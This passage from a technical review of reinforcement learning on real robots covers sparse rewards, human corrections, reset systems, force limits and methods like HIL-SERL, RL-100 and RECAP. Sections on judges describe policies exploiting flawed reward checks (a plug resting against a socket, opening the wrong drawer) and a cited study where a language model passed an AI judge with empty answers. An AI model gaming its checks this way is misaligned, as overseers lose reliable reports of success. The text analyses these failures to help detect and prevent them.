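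Until the first success, failures teach the robot almost nothing. Many RL methods train a value function, or critic, written Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. With a sparse reward, learning goes like this:

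1. Before any success, r is 0 at every step. The critic learns to predict 0 everywhere, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer one action to another.
2. The robot plugs in the charger for the first time. Training raises the estimate for its last action toward 1.
3. Repeated training passes this value backward to earlier actions, and it shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back.
4. The policy shifts toward actions with higher estimates and succeeds more often. Both successes and failures now help to separate good actions from bad ones.

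A reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure provides an average of about 0.72 bits of information per attempt when the robot succeeds one time in five. That is about 65 times as much as when it succeeds one time in 1,024, where the average is only 0.011 bits.

The formula is crude because real tasks rarely require every decision to be right. A robot can often recover after drifting off course, and a policy that chooses action chunks makes fewer decisions. But q = 0.5 is a high estimate for an arm that has to choose seven numbers at once. Whatever the exact values, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, so a developer needs a way to avoid starting with random movements.

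### Seven arms and half a million grasps

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) at Google came close to training robots from reward alone. Seven arms picked objects out of bins. The reward was 1 if the robot held an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each step. To check the result, the robot dropped the object and software compared camera images, so nobody had to judge the grasps. People replaced the objects every four hours during business hours, and the arms ran unattended at night and on weekends.

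QT-Opt has a critic but no separate policy network. To choose an action, it draws 64 random candidates, scores them with the critic and fits a bell curve to the best six. It then draws 64 more candidates from that curve and scores them.

The team collected 580,000 grasps over four months. A critic trained only on these recordings succeeded in 87% of attempts on new objects. After another 28,000 grasps with the latest policy, which added only 5% to the data, success rose to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that fresh attempts correct the cases where the critic had overestimated an action's value. The robots also learned methods that nobody had shown them, such as pushing blocks apart before grasping one, knocking over a ketchup bottle to pick it up more easily, and following a ball that rolled away.

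Nobody demonstrated a grasp, but the robots started with a simple program the team wrote because they expected random movements to succeed very rarely. The program made roughly sensible grasps and succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. The robots switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50% of the time. The task was also short, with at most 20 steps per attempt.

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to 12 tasks. The robots had to pick up any object, pick up a particular one such as a toy carrot, or place an object on a plate or in one section of it. The dataset grew to about 800,000 attempts over 16 months, a total of 9,600 robot hours according to the project page.

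Each attempt took about 25 seconds, including the reset, in which a motorized bin tipped the objects back. A robot running nonstop could make about 3,300 attempts a day. Over the 16 months, which included a pandemic closure and a move to another laboratory, the average was only about 240 a day. That is still about 7,000 a month, 12 times the number of demonstrations each RT-1 robot recorded per month, although a demonstration carries far more information. The time per attempt also casts doubt on QT-Opt's published total of 800 robot hours, which works out to five seconds per grasp. At 25 seconds each, those grasps would have taken about 4,000 hours.

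MT-Opt also began with scripts, which succeeded about 10% of the time at picking and 47% at placing. Easy tasks then provided the first successes for harder ones. If a robot trying to lift any object happens to lift a toy sausage, software can relabel the attempt as a success at lifting sausages. Relabeling produced 11,200 such successes, compared with 800 from attempts at the sausage task itself.

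Failures were also valuable. A policy trained on all the sausage successes, but only on the 4,600 failures from that task, succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task policy also learned from failures in other tasks, many of them successful grasps of the wrong object, and it succeeded 39% of the time.

MT-Opt generally succeeded more often at tasks it had practiced more. It succeeded 89% of the time at lifting any object, which it had attempted 635,000 times, but only 29% of the time at lifting a box, which it had attempted about 6,000 times. Its average over the 12 tasks was 58%. RT-1, which learned by copying demonstrations, later reached 97% on familiar instructions. The two systems had different tasks and tests, so these numbers aren't a direct comparison of the methods, but they help explain why developers of general robot policies turned to imitation.

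### Twenty demonstrations and a 3D mouse

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced practice to about two hours per task on average by giving the robot human help. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a small policy for each task in four stages:

1. An operator teleoperates the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. The team uses them to train a classifier that supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
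2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into one store of data. The robot's own attempts will go into another.
3. The robot starts to practice, and every training batch takes half of its data from each store. The critic can therefore learn from successes before the robot has achieved any.
4. A person watches with a 3D mouse and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state from which it can't recover. The person's corrections go into both stores. Interventions become shorter and rarer as the policy improves, and eventually stop.

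A takeover may help because it lowers H in the q^H formula. If the person brings the plug to within ten decisions of the socket and lets go, the robot has to get ten decisions right instead of 50. But Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the critic then overestimates how well the robot is doing and training can become unstable.

The HIL-SERL paper compared its method with HG-DAgger, the form of imitation in which a person takes over during autonomous attempts. On most tasks, HG-DAgger had the same number of demonstrations and attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions. For flipping an object in a pan, where corrections are impractical, the imitation policy learned from 200 demonstrations instead. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task in this comparison.

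| Task | Hours of practice | Imitation success (%) | Imitation time (s) | HIL-SERL time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
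| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average of all separately trained tasks | 2 | 50 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

The USB task is the closest to plugging in a charger. The robot had to pick up a loose cable, insert the plug and let go, and it learned to drop the plug and grasp it again if the first grip was bad. With 100 successes in 100 trials, the true success rate is probably at least 97%, but only in conditions like those the robot practiced in. The hours of practice don't include the time for setting up each task.

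The team also removed parts of the human help on three tasks. The numbers are success rates in percent.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without demonstrations or corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL with 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

RL without human help failed on every task, as the exploration formula would predict. Starting RL with demonstrations was enough for flipping, which is short and mostly a single quick movement, but not for the dashboard task, where two arms have to coordinate over a longer time. More demonstrations did not improve imitation on the flipping task, which succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. RL reached 100%, so the demonstrations were enough to start RL but not enough for imitation alone to learn the task reliably.

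Developers can get locked into human knowledge, as Sutton warns, but whether they do depends on how they use it. Luo and colleagues also tested three RL methods that tie the policy more closely to demonstrations than HIL-SERL does, giving each method 200 demonstrations. One adds a learned correction to the output of an imitation policy, another chooses between the actions of an imitation policy and an RL policy, and the third penalizes actions that differ from the demonstrated ones. They averaged 32%, 57% and 33% on the three tasks. HIL-SERL uses demonstrations as examples for the critic to evaluate, so its policy can abandon any of the operator's habits that lead to less reward.

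### More demonstrations, then practice

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) put more work into the starting policy. They trained a diffusion policy by imitation for each of eight tasks, including folding boxes and towels, pouring, unscrewing a nut, bowling and putting oranges in a juicer. They ruled out starting from scratch on real hardware as too expensive and unsafe. For most tasks, a person pressed a key to give a reward of 1 when the robot succeeded, and the team added small penalties for slow or jerky movement.

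The policy then improved in two rounds. In the offline round, the team repeatedly had the robot make a batch of attempts, then trained the policy on everything recorded so far. The method limits how far each update can change the policy and accepts an update only if the recorded data suggests it will help. In the online round, the policy trained on its own latest attempts, which removed the rare failures that remained. The team kept this round short because it needs the most resets and human attention.

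| Stage | Average data per task | Hours per task | Average success afterward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 115 demonstrations | 1.8 | 68 (best imitation baseline) |
| Offline RL | 566 attempts | 6.5 | 92 |
| Online RL | 434 attempts | 5.6 | 100 |

Lei and colleagues' averages match their totals only if they divided by seven tasks instead of eight, so the true averages may be about an eighth lower. The whole project totaled about 97 hours, and demonstrations made up 13% of that. Leaving them out would have saved little time, even if the robot could have found its first success without them.

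The hardest tasks improved most. The success rate for box folding rose from 48% under imitation to 96% after offline RL, and for pouring it rose from 48% to 92%. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 evaluation trials, but most tasks had only 50 trials per policy, so the true success rate on one of those tasks could still be as low as 94%. The evidence is stronger for towel folding, which had 250 successes in a row.

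The robot also became faster. On box folding, successful attempts took 41 seconds with the final policy and 65 seconds with one of the imitation baselines. Part of the gain came from a version of the network that computes actions faster, but the robot also needed a third fewer steps. Lei and colleagues compared the robot's speed directly with people's on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. The robot succeeded 20 times in the time it took the expert who had recorded the demonstrations to succeed 17 times and a beginner 13 times. This was the only task with a dense reward, which scored the block's position at every step. The result therefore shows that a robot can become faster through practice than the person who demonstrated the task, but not that a simple success signal is enough.

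These robots started from 804 demonstrations and made about 7,000 practice attempts in total, or about nine per demonstration. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for each human proof. Robots gather experience much more slowly than software because they have to move real objects, and somebody often has to put the objects back.

Later methods have also kept demonstrations. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with a person correcting the robot. On physical robots, learning without demonstrations has worked mainly for short tasks such as grasping, with automatic resets and a hand-written program to produce the first successes. It is easier in games and simulators, where failed attempts have little consequence.

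### Why these policies stay narrow

HIL-SERL and RL-100 produce a separate policy for each task. HIL-SERL's policies don't need an instruction because each does only one job, and the team crops the camera images to the area that matters for that job. A reward for inserting one memory card also doesn't favor policies that could insert a different part or work in another room. Lei and colleagues add that HIL-SERL's tests typically restricted the robot's movements, such as how far the wrist could turn, and mostly involved short tasks. These restrictions kept practice safe and quick but would make some jobs, such as folding a box, harder to learn.

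*Semantics-to-Contact* criticizes such methods for using RL to learn the whole task, including parts that may not need it, and for not explicitly preparing the policy for changes in what the camera sees. To plug in a charger, for instance, the robot has to find and pick up the plug before the difficult last centimeter. A pretrained model could probably handle the approach in many rooms, while a small policy that has practiced on one table may fail under different lighting.

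RL-100's policies cope with moderate changes. Without retraining, they averaged 90% success across six variations, such as pouring water instead of nuts or folding towels of unfamiliar shapes. With one to three hours of additional training, the robot succeeded every time with a different towel and a new arrangement of bowling pins, but only 60% of the time when pouring into a new container. A juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. But these are all versions of tasks the robot had already practiced, and Lei and colleagues did not test whether a policy that folds boxes could fold a shirt.

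MT-Opt shows that practicing enough tasks can help a robot learn new ones. The policy trained on all 12 tasks lifted objects 89% of the time and placed them 85% of the time, compared with 82% and 63% for a policy trained on only those two tasks from the same recordings. The 12-task policy was then trained on two new tasks, picking up a cloth and covering an object with it. After 11,000 attempts at the first and 3,000 at the second, which took seven robots less than a day, it succeeded 70% and 44% of the time. Without the data from the earlier tasks, the success rates were 33% and 5%.

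Getting the new tasks to 92% and 79% success took another 16,000 attempts. The 21,000 attempts at picking up the cloth amount to about 146 robot hours, whereas Cowling's small imitation policy learned its ball task from less than half an hour of demonstrations. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but practice clearly took a lot of robot time to add a simple skill. The team also got better results by sharing data only between similar tasks, which gave an average success rate of 58%, compared with 35% when they used every attempt as training data for all 12 tasks.

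Starting RL from a larger model is one way to combine generalization with practice. Xu and colleagues at Physical Intelligence note that small policies trained by RL lack the generalization of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and they started from a VLA model instead. It succeeded at a difficult screw insertion 20% of the time before practice and 65% after.

When a robot must do many tasks, the data and time needed for training depend mainly on the number of separate policies. If RL-100's averages held for 1,000 unrelated tasks, training a policy for each would take 115,000 demonstrations, almost as many as RT-1 needed, and about 14,000 hours of recording and practice. The robots would be far more reliable than RT-1 at the tasks they had practiced, but without shared training, that practice would not help them do a new task.

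## Setting up the reward, the resets and the human supervision

Practice replaces most of the demonstrations, but it creates other work. People have to define success, arrange for someone or something to score each attempt, reset the scene afterward and keep the robot from breaking things.

### What counts as success

The instruction "plug in the charger" does not fully define success. The team has to decide whether the plug must sit fully in the socket, whether the robot must let go, how long it may take, and whether knocking over a cup on the way matters. RL trains the policy to maximize reward, so the policy may sacrifice anything the reward rule leaves out.

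Published success rates depend on these choices too. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents run the robots' practice. It reports 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes, but allows the robot eight retries in each attempt. If the tries were independent, a 40% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 99%. But the robot sees each failure before it tries again, so the figure measures recovery as well as precision. A customer may want that, but the figure isn't comparable with 99% on the first try.

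### Who or what judges the attempt

The simplest judge is a person who watches each attempt and presses a key at the end, as in RL Token and for most of RL-100's tasks. This needs no setup, but someone has to watch every attempt.

Sensors can take over judging success if it leaves a physical trace. For the pin task, ENPIRE's check combines the camera's view of the pin, the depth the hand has reached and an estimate of the contact force. People supplied a few minutes of labeled successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed, and the coding agents wrote the check. A similar check for threading a zip tie uses two camera views, because a loose strap can look threaded from a single view. A charger allows an even better test: whether current flows.

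When no sensor can detect success, a team can train a classifier on labeled images, as Luo and colleagues did for HIL-SERL. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains policies on attempts generated by a video model and scored by a classifier. The team trained one classifier on 2,000 simulated attempts and used 500 more to set the score threshold for success. The classifier labeled 468 of 500 attempts correctly, or 93.6%. It missed only 8 of the 276 successes but accepted 24 of the 224 failures, almost 11%. Missed successes slow learning by withholding rewards the robot should have received, and accepted failures reward the wrong behavior.

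For each real-robot task, the team used 50 labeled attempts to train the classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Even a perfect score on 15 attempts can't rule out an error rate of nearly 20%.

General vision-language models can judge whether a robot succeeded without being trained for that task. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five of them photos from before and after each attempt and asked whether the robot had succeeded. On 100 pairs of photos, the models matched human labels 95% to 100% of the time. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, matched all 100 and took 2.6 seconds on average. A perfect score on 100 pairs still allows a true error rate as high as about 3%, and these tasks had obvious results, such as a cube in a bowl or an open drawer. A plug that stops a millimeter short would be much harder to judge from a photo.

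Smaller models that judge from less information can do much worse. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-VL, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and trained three judges on recordings from 24 sources, mostly real robots. One judge classifies whether the task is complete, another estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third picks which of two images is closer to the goal. The training labels came from timing alone, so a frame 70% of the way through a recording counted as 70% progress.

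The completion judge was right 69.38% of the time, compared with 69.23% for the untrained model, so training added practically nothing. The progress judge came within 0.2 of the label 50.6% of the time, up from 42.0% before training. If all 11 labels were equally common, random guesses would be that close about 40% of the time. These figures don't measure agreement with people, and some of the errors may be in the labels, since a recording can continue after the task is finished.

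The progress judge was still useful for sorting attempts. The team collected 60 real attempts on each of four tasks, scored them and trained the policy to copy the better ones. Success at opening a drawer rose from 28 of 60 trials to 37, and the other three tasks improved too. When the untrained Qwen3-VL scored the attempts instead, the robot opened the drawer in only 11 of 60 trials. For pulling a tissue from a box, however, the untrained model's scores led to slightly more successes than the trained judge's, 57 to 53. Practice scored by a poor judge can therefore leave a robot worse off than no practice, and a judge that works for one task may not work for the next.

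### How a policy exploits a small error

Suppose the judge for the charger task marks 2% of failures as successes, all of them cases where the plug rests against the front of the socket but looks inserted from the camera's angle. The starting policy succeeds 20% of the time. The table shows the results of 1,000 attempts at each stage of training.

| Stage | Real successes | False successes | Other failures | Judge reports | True success rate |
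|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 200 | 16 | 784 | 21.6% | 20.0% |
| The policy no longer makes the failures that the judge catches | 926 | 74 | 0 | 100% | 92.6% |
| The policy has learned that false successes pay more | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The second row follows from a common simplified model of RL. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β makes training favor high-reward attempts more strongly. Real and false successes both earn 1, so both grow by the same factor and stay in the ratio of 200 to 16. The only failures left are the ones the judge can't recognize, so it now passes every failure, compared with 2% of the old policy's failures.

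The third row is a result of discounting. If a real insertion takes 100 steps and resting the plug against the socket takes 50, then with γ at 0.99 the real success is worth 0.37 and the false one 0.61, so the best policy under this reward never plugs in the charger.

A judge that passed a random 2% of failures would do far less harm, since no particular way of failing would earn more reward than another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews both kinds of error in training language models. In one study, models generally still learned, sometimes more slowly, when the checker was wrong on up to 40% of the questions, although one model collapsed at 30%. In another, the model found a blind spot in an AI judge, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Empty answers made up 88% of the answers the judge wrongly passed.

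The charger team could have found the problem before practice began. Of the 216 attempts the judge passed, 16 (7.4%) were false successes. A person who watched 50 of those 216 would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one false success, compared with 55% for 50 attempts chosen from all 1,000.

### The wrong drawer

When a robot exploits its judge, the judge's score usually keeps climbing while real success stalls or falls. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case of exploitation in which real success also rose. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a published model that scores a robot's attempt from video and an instruction. Success rose by 10 percentage points from 17%, but attempts that opened the upper drawer instead rose by 11 points from 14%. When the simulator itself supplied the reward, success rose by 14 points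 and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

The same thing happened on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained on the simulator's signal.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures had made little progress, which made them easy to recognize. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. In one set of attempts, the cutoff Robometer's developers use to declare success accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and 73% of the real successes.

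The simplified model of RL explains the result. An outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32, so training increased both. This gives a check that a team can run before any practice:

1. Let the starting policy make a batch of attempts. The *CriticHack* experiments used 120 to 512, compared with 5,040 in a training run.
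2. Have a person sort them into successes, failures that look like successes (such as the wrong drawer) and other failures.
3. Score all of them with the judge.
4. If the lookalike failures score above the average of the attempts they could replace, expect practice to make them more common, and fix the judge first.

*CriticHack* tried the check in nine studies, and the check's forecast was right in all of them. Seven of the nine forecasts were made before training.

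Training more gently only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. In simulation, the team fixed the reward by returning every object the instruction didn't name to its original place after each attempt, then re-rendering the images and scoring those. When the task was to stack one cube and ignore another, training on the ordinary Robometer reward had raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the repaired reward, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

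A team with only real robots can't re-render the scene, but it can label the false successes as failures and retrain the judge on them, or add a sensor or a second camera. Someone should also watch a sample of the attempts the judge passes throughout practice, because new kinds of false success can appear as the policy changes.

### Sparse rewards and progress rewards

A progress reward gives the robot credit throughout a task, not only at the end. This can speed up learning on long tasks, but it also creates new ways to earn reward without finishing. If the robot receives its estimated progress as reward at every step, holding the plug just outside the socket, where estimated progress is 0.9, earns 90 over 100 steps, while inserting it within 20 steps earns at most 20.

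One solution is to pay for changes in progress. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, split simulated tasks into stages such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Within each stage, a score Φ between 0 and 1 rises as the robot gets closer to that stage's goal. The reward at each step becomes

r′ = r + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where r is the original sparse reward. Ignoring the discount, moving from Φ = 0.2 to Φ = 0.6 earns 0.4, moving back costs 0.4, and hovering earns nothing. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and leave only the values at the start and the end. If Φ is zero once the attempt is over, the best policy is therefore the same as with the sparse reward, but the robot gets feedback much sooner.

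With these rewards, average success on four simulated tasks was 93.4%, compared with 70.5% for an earlier RL method without them. Most of the gain came from two tasks that require precision. Success rose from 64.0% to 92.7% at stacking cubes and from 32.0% to 89.7% at standing a peg upright. Success at pushing a cube stayed at about 96%. However, someone had to write the rules for each task, and the rules use the exact positions of the gripper and the objects. A simulator provides these positions, but a real robot has to estimate them. Luo and colleagues avoided such rewards in HIL-SERL because designing them for each task takes time. They found a success signal sufficient when combined with demonstrations and corrections.

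A model can also learn a progress signal from successes and failures. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained eVTA₀ to estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed, given the instruction and the last five observations. For each simulated benchmark, it learned from 1,600 attempts by an existing policy, of which 890 succeeded. At the end of an attempt, the training target is the result, with partial credit for failures that came close. At every earlier moment, the target is the model's own estimate one step later, so the result gradually influences the estimates for earlier moments, as in a critic.

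The reward at each step is the estimate minus 1, which is never positive, so the robot can't gain by dragging out an attempt. But if the robot can end an attempt by failing, for example by tripping a safety limit, it may lose less reward by giving up early than by finishing the task. A team would then need a larger penalty for such failures.

On 400 simulated attempts from the LIBERO benchmark, eVTA₀'s final estimates had a mean squared error of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for a version of Robometer fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations and 0.48 for a method that prompts GPT-5. The comparison favors eVTA₀ because its training and test attempts came from the same policy. This match is also its practical advantage, since a judge needs training on the kinds of failure that the robot makes.

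On LIBERO's longest tasks, training a policy for 6,400 attempts with eVTA₀ as the reward raised success by 10.8 points. The same number of attempts lowered success by 1.4 points with a plain 1-or-0 reward and by 13.8 points with Robometer. On the other three groups of tasks, eVTA₀ raised success by 5.4 to 13.8 points.

On a real robot, the team ran two rounds of 50 practice attempts and retrained the judge in each. Success at picking a carrot off a moving conveyor rose from 32 of 50 trials to 42, and success at placing one shuttlecock on another rose from 30 to 43. With a judge trained only once on all 100 attempts, the robot succeeded 36 times with the carrot and 39 times with the shuttlecock. The advantage of retraining is small enough that it could be due to chance.

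The same paper found a weakness in judges that estimate progress. The researchers played successful demonstrations backward, which should make the scores fall. But the scores from TOPReward, which uses an untrained vision-language model, rose almost as steadily backward as forward. On one benchmark, the correlation between score and time was 0.81 backward and 0.79 forward. Such a judge mostly measures how long the video has been running. Any team that uses a progress model can run this test on a few of its own recordings in minutes.

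### Putting the scene back

A person can reset almost any scene, but has to do so after every attempt. Fixtures such as MT-Opt's motorized bin work for simple tasks, and ENPIRE's coding agents write reset programs for harder ones. To reset the task of seating a graphics card, for example, the program finds the card with a camera, grips it, pulls it out of the slot and passes it to the other arm. It checks the gripper's motor torque to make sure the card isn't slipping.

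These programs return the robot to the moment just before the hardest part, such as holding a pin above its hole. The robot then practices the insertion but not the approach, so something else has to bring the pin to the hole reliably.

A second policy can also undo the task. *RADAR* (2026), a system that collects robot data without people, plans each reset as the reverse of the task, so "pick up the cup" is followed by "place the cup down". If the task succeeds but the reset fails, the system keeps the recording of the task, discards the reset and plans a new task from the scene's current state.

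Fang and colleagues avoided resetting the scene, because putting objects back after a failure can be harder than the task itself. They gave a robot four pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. After each attempt, a vision-language model identified the tasks that were possible in the current scene. The software then chose among them at random, favoring those the robot had recently failed most often. By human count, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9% over five training runs. The vision-language model's count ended at 70.4%, so the policy had not learned to get failures scored as successes.

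In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, or one every 47 seconds. A person had to step in 30 times. In 21 of these cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 it had left objects hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

Plugging in a charger suits this approach because unplugging it sets up the next attempt. A cut zip tie can't be reused, so tasks like cutting one need new material for every attempt.

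### Limits on force and speed

A robot learning by practice makes movements that no operator would, so a team has to set limits before the first attempt. HIL-SERL's low-level controller acts like a spring between the hand and its target position, and keeps the target within a fixed distance of the hand. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter and a limit of 1 cm, for example, the hand could push with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of 1 kg, whatever the policy commanded. A plug that missed the socket would then press gently against it instead of bending its pins.

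ENPIRE also limits where and how the robot may move. Breaking a limit ends the attempt as a failure and starts a reset. A separate limit on the gripper's torque makes the robot stall on a misaligned part before it damages anything, which lets eight two-armed stations run unattended. Speed limits matter more as training goes on, because a discounted reward encourages the policy to move faster.

Even gentle contact wears out hardware when a robot repeats it often enough. A robot making one attempt every 47 seconds would plug in a charger more than 1,800 times a day. A loosened socket makes the task easier, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in the policy. Worn gripper pads make it harder. Teams can catch both effects by replacing the parts regularly and testing an old version of the policy alongside the new one.

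### How many robots one person can watch

| Job | People needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting the robot as it moves, early in practice | One person per robot |
| Correcting it only when an alarm or a colleague calls | One person for several robots |
| Scoring attempts by eye | One person for several robots, if they can score from saved video |
| Checking a sample of an automatic judge's verdicts | One person for many robots |
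| Resetting by hand after every attempt | One person for a few robots, if resets are quick |
| Clearing up when an automatic reset fails | One person for several robots |
| Setting force and speed limits | Mostly done once per task |

Correcting the robot takes the most attention at the start of training. When *BEE* (2026) tested HIL-SERL and a similar method with a small amount of robot data, the operator had to control the robot for almost all of every attempt. The RL Token method also needs an operator during training. In the version that *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used for comparison, the operator corrected the robot and decided when to switch between the large model and the small policy being trained.

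As with HIL-SERL, operators in *EXPO-FT* (2026) had stopped intervening by the end of training. *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically, so one person can share control of several robots. Its intervention rate started higher than that of Sirius, an earlier system, but fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of fine-tuning, while Sirius's fell by 8.8.

*HELP* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has two people supervise twelve robots and divides their work by skill. One stays at the remote controls and takes over when a robot needs help, while the other walks the floor, resets scenes and calls for takeovers. The policies reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks and completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as the model they started from.

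A team can run a short trial to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. The robot in Fang and colleagues' six-hour run needed help about five times an hour. If each rescue took two minutes, one robot would take up ten minutes of a person's hour, and six robots would take up all of it. Since robots sometimes need help at the same time and a waiting robot makes no attempts, three or four robots per person would be more realistic until rescues become rarer or faster.

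## Improving a pretrained model by practice on real robots

Developers who start from a pretrained VLA model rarely have to wait for a first success. When Stanford researchers tested the *EXPO-FT* system on eight tasks, models trained on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task already succeeded in about two thirds of attempts. Practice then has to remove the remaining failures and make the robot faster. This is hard because a VLA model has billions of parameters, whereas HIL-SERL updates only a small network continually while the robot works. The standard RL update also needs a quantity that is hard to get from most current VLA models.

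Physical Intelligence has published two methods that avoid the problem. RECAP, from November 2025, retrains the whole model between batches of attempts. RL Token, from April 2026, leaves the model unchanged during practice and trains a small policy to adjust the model's movements.

### RECAP: labeling actions as good or bad

Amin and colleagues built RECAP on a version of π0.6, which has a 4-billion-parameter part for images and language and a smaller part, with 860 million parameters, for movements. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of the target task. A round of practice then goes like this:

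1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes. All of it joins the demonstrations in one dataset.
2. Software turns the labels into rewards. Every step costs 1 point, except that the last step of a success costs nothing and the last step of a failure carries a large penalty. With 50 actions a second, a box that takes the full 600 seconds allowed costs about 30,000 points, so the penalty has to be larger than that for a slow success to score higher than a quick failure.
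3. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left.
4. Software works out the advantage of each action by comparing the value function's predictions at the start and end of the next 50 steps, or one second: A = (rewards over the 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before).
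5. If the advantage is above a threshold, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
6. The VLA model trains on all the data by ordinary imitation, with the label as an extra line of text in its input.
7. When the robot works, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the value function predicts 500 more steps at some point in the charger task. If it predicts 430 one second later, the robot has taken 50 steps and come 70 steps closer to finishing, so A = −50 − 430 + 500 = +20. If the plug catches on the edge of the socket and the prediction falls only to 480, A is −30.

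The threshold determines how selective the policy becomes. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the latest attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because demonstrations of that task had produced a reliable but slow policy.

Asking for "positive" works because it changes the mix of actions that the policy has learned to produce:

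π(a | positive) = π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive)

Suppose the robot pushes the plug straight into the socket 20% of the time and probes around the socket 80% of the time. If 90% of the straight pushes and 30% of the probes get a positive label, then 42% of all actions do. When the policy is given "positive" as input, it pushes straight 43% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 / 0.42). The bad actions are also useful, because the model learns from them which movements go with "negative".

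Developers can strengthen the effect without more training. Because training leaves out the label for a random 30% of examples, the model can also act without one. Software can compare the model's outputs with and without the label and move the robot further in the direction that the label shifts it. In the example, squaring the factor P(positive | a) / P(positive) raises straight pushes to 69%. Too much strengthening can make the robot's movements overly aggressive, so Amin and colleagues used only moderate settings.

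### Why RECAP avoids policy gradients

Policy gradients are the most common way to use an advantage. They change the network's weights in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(a | o)

where o is what the robot observes and ∇ gives the direction of change that makes the action more probable. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The calculation requires the probability that the policy gave to the action. A model that outputs action tokens, like RT-2, computes it directly. A flow-matching model refines a movement in several steps, and working out the probability of the finished movement is difficult. RECAP doesn't need it, because each update is the same kind of supervised training that the model received before practice.

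Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, also needs new attempts after every few updates, and a robot takes hours to make a few hundred. Amin and colleagues tested a version of PPO adapted to flow matching, along with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies every action with a weight that rises steeply with its advantage. Much of the data gets little weight, so AWR mostly imitates the better actions.

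Both methods learned from attempts RECAP had collected on the T-shirt task. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. PPO stayed stable only when the team tightly limited each update, and it did not perform well. Both struggled to improve on the policy they started from. The comparison covers a single task, and PPO is poorly suited to a fixed batch of old attempts, so policy gradients might do better where new attempts are easy to collect.

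### What RECAP's practice achieved

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
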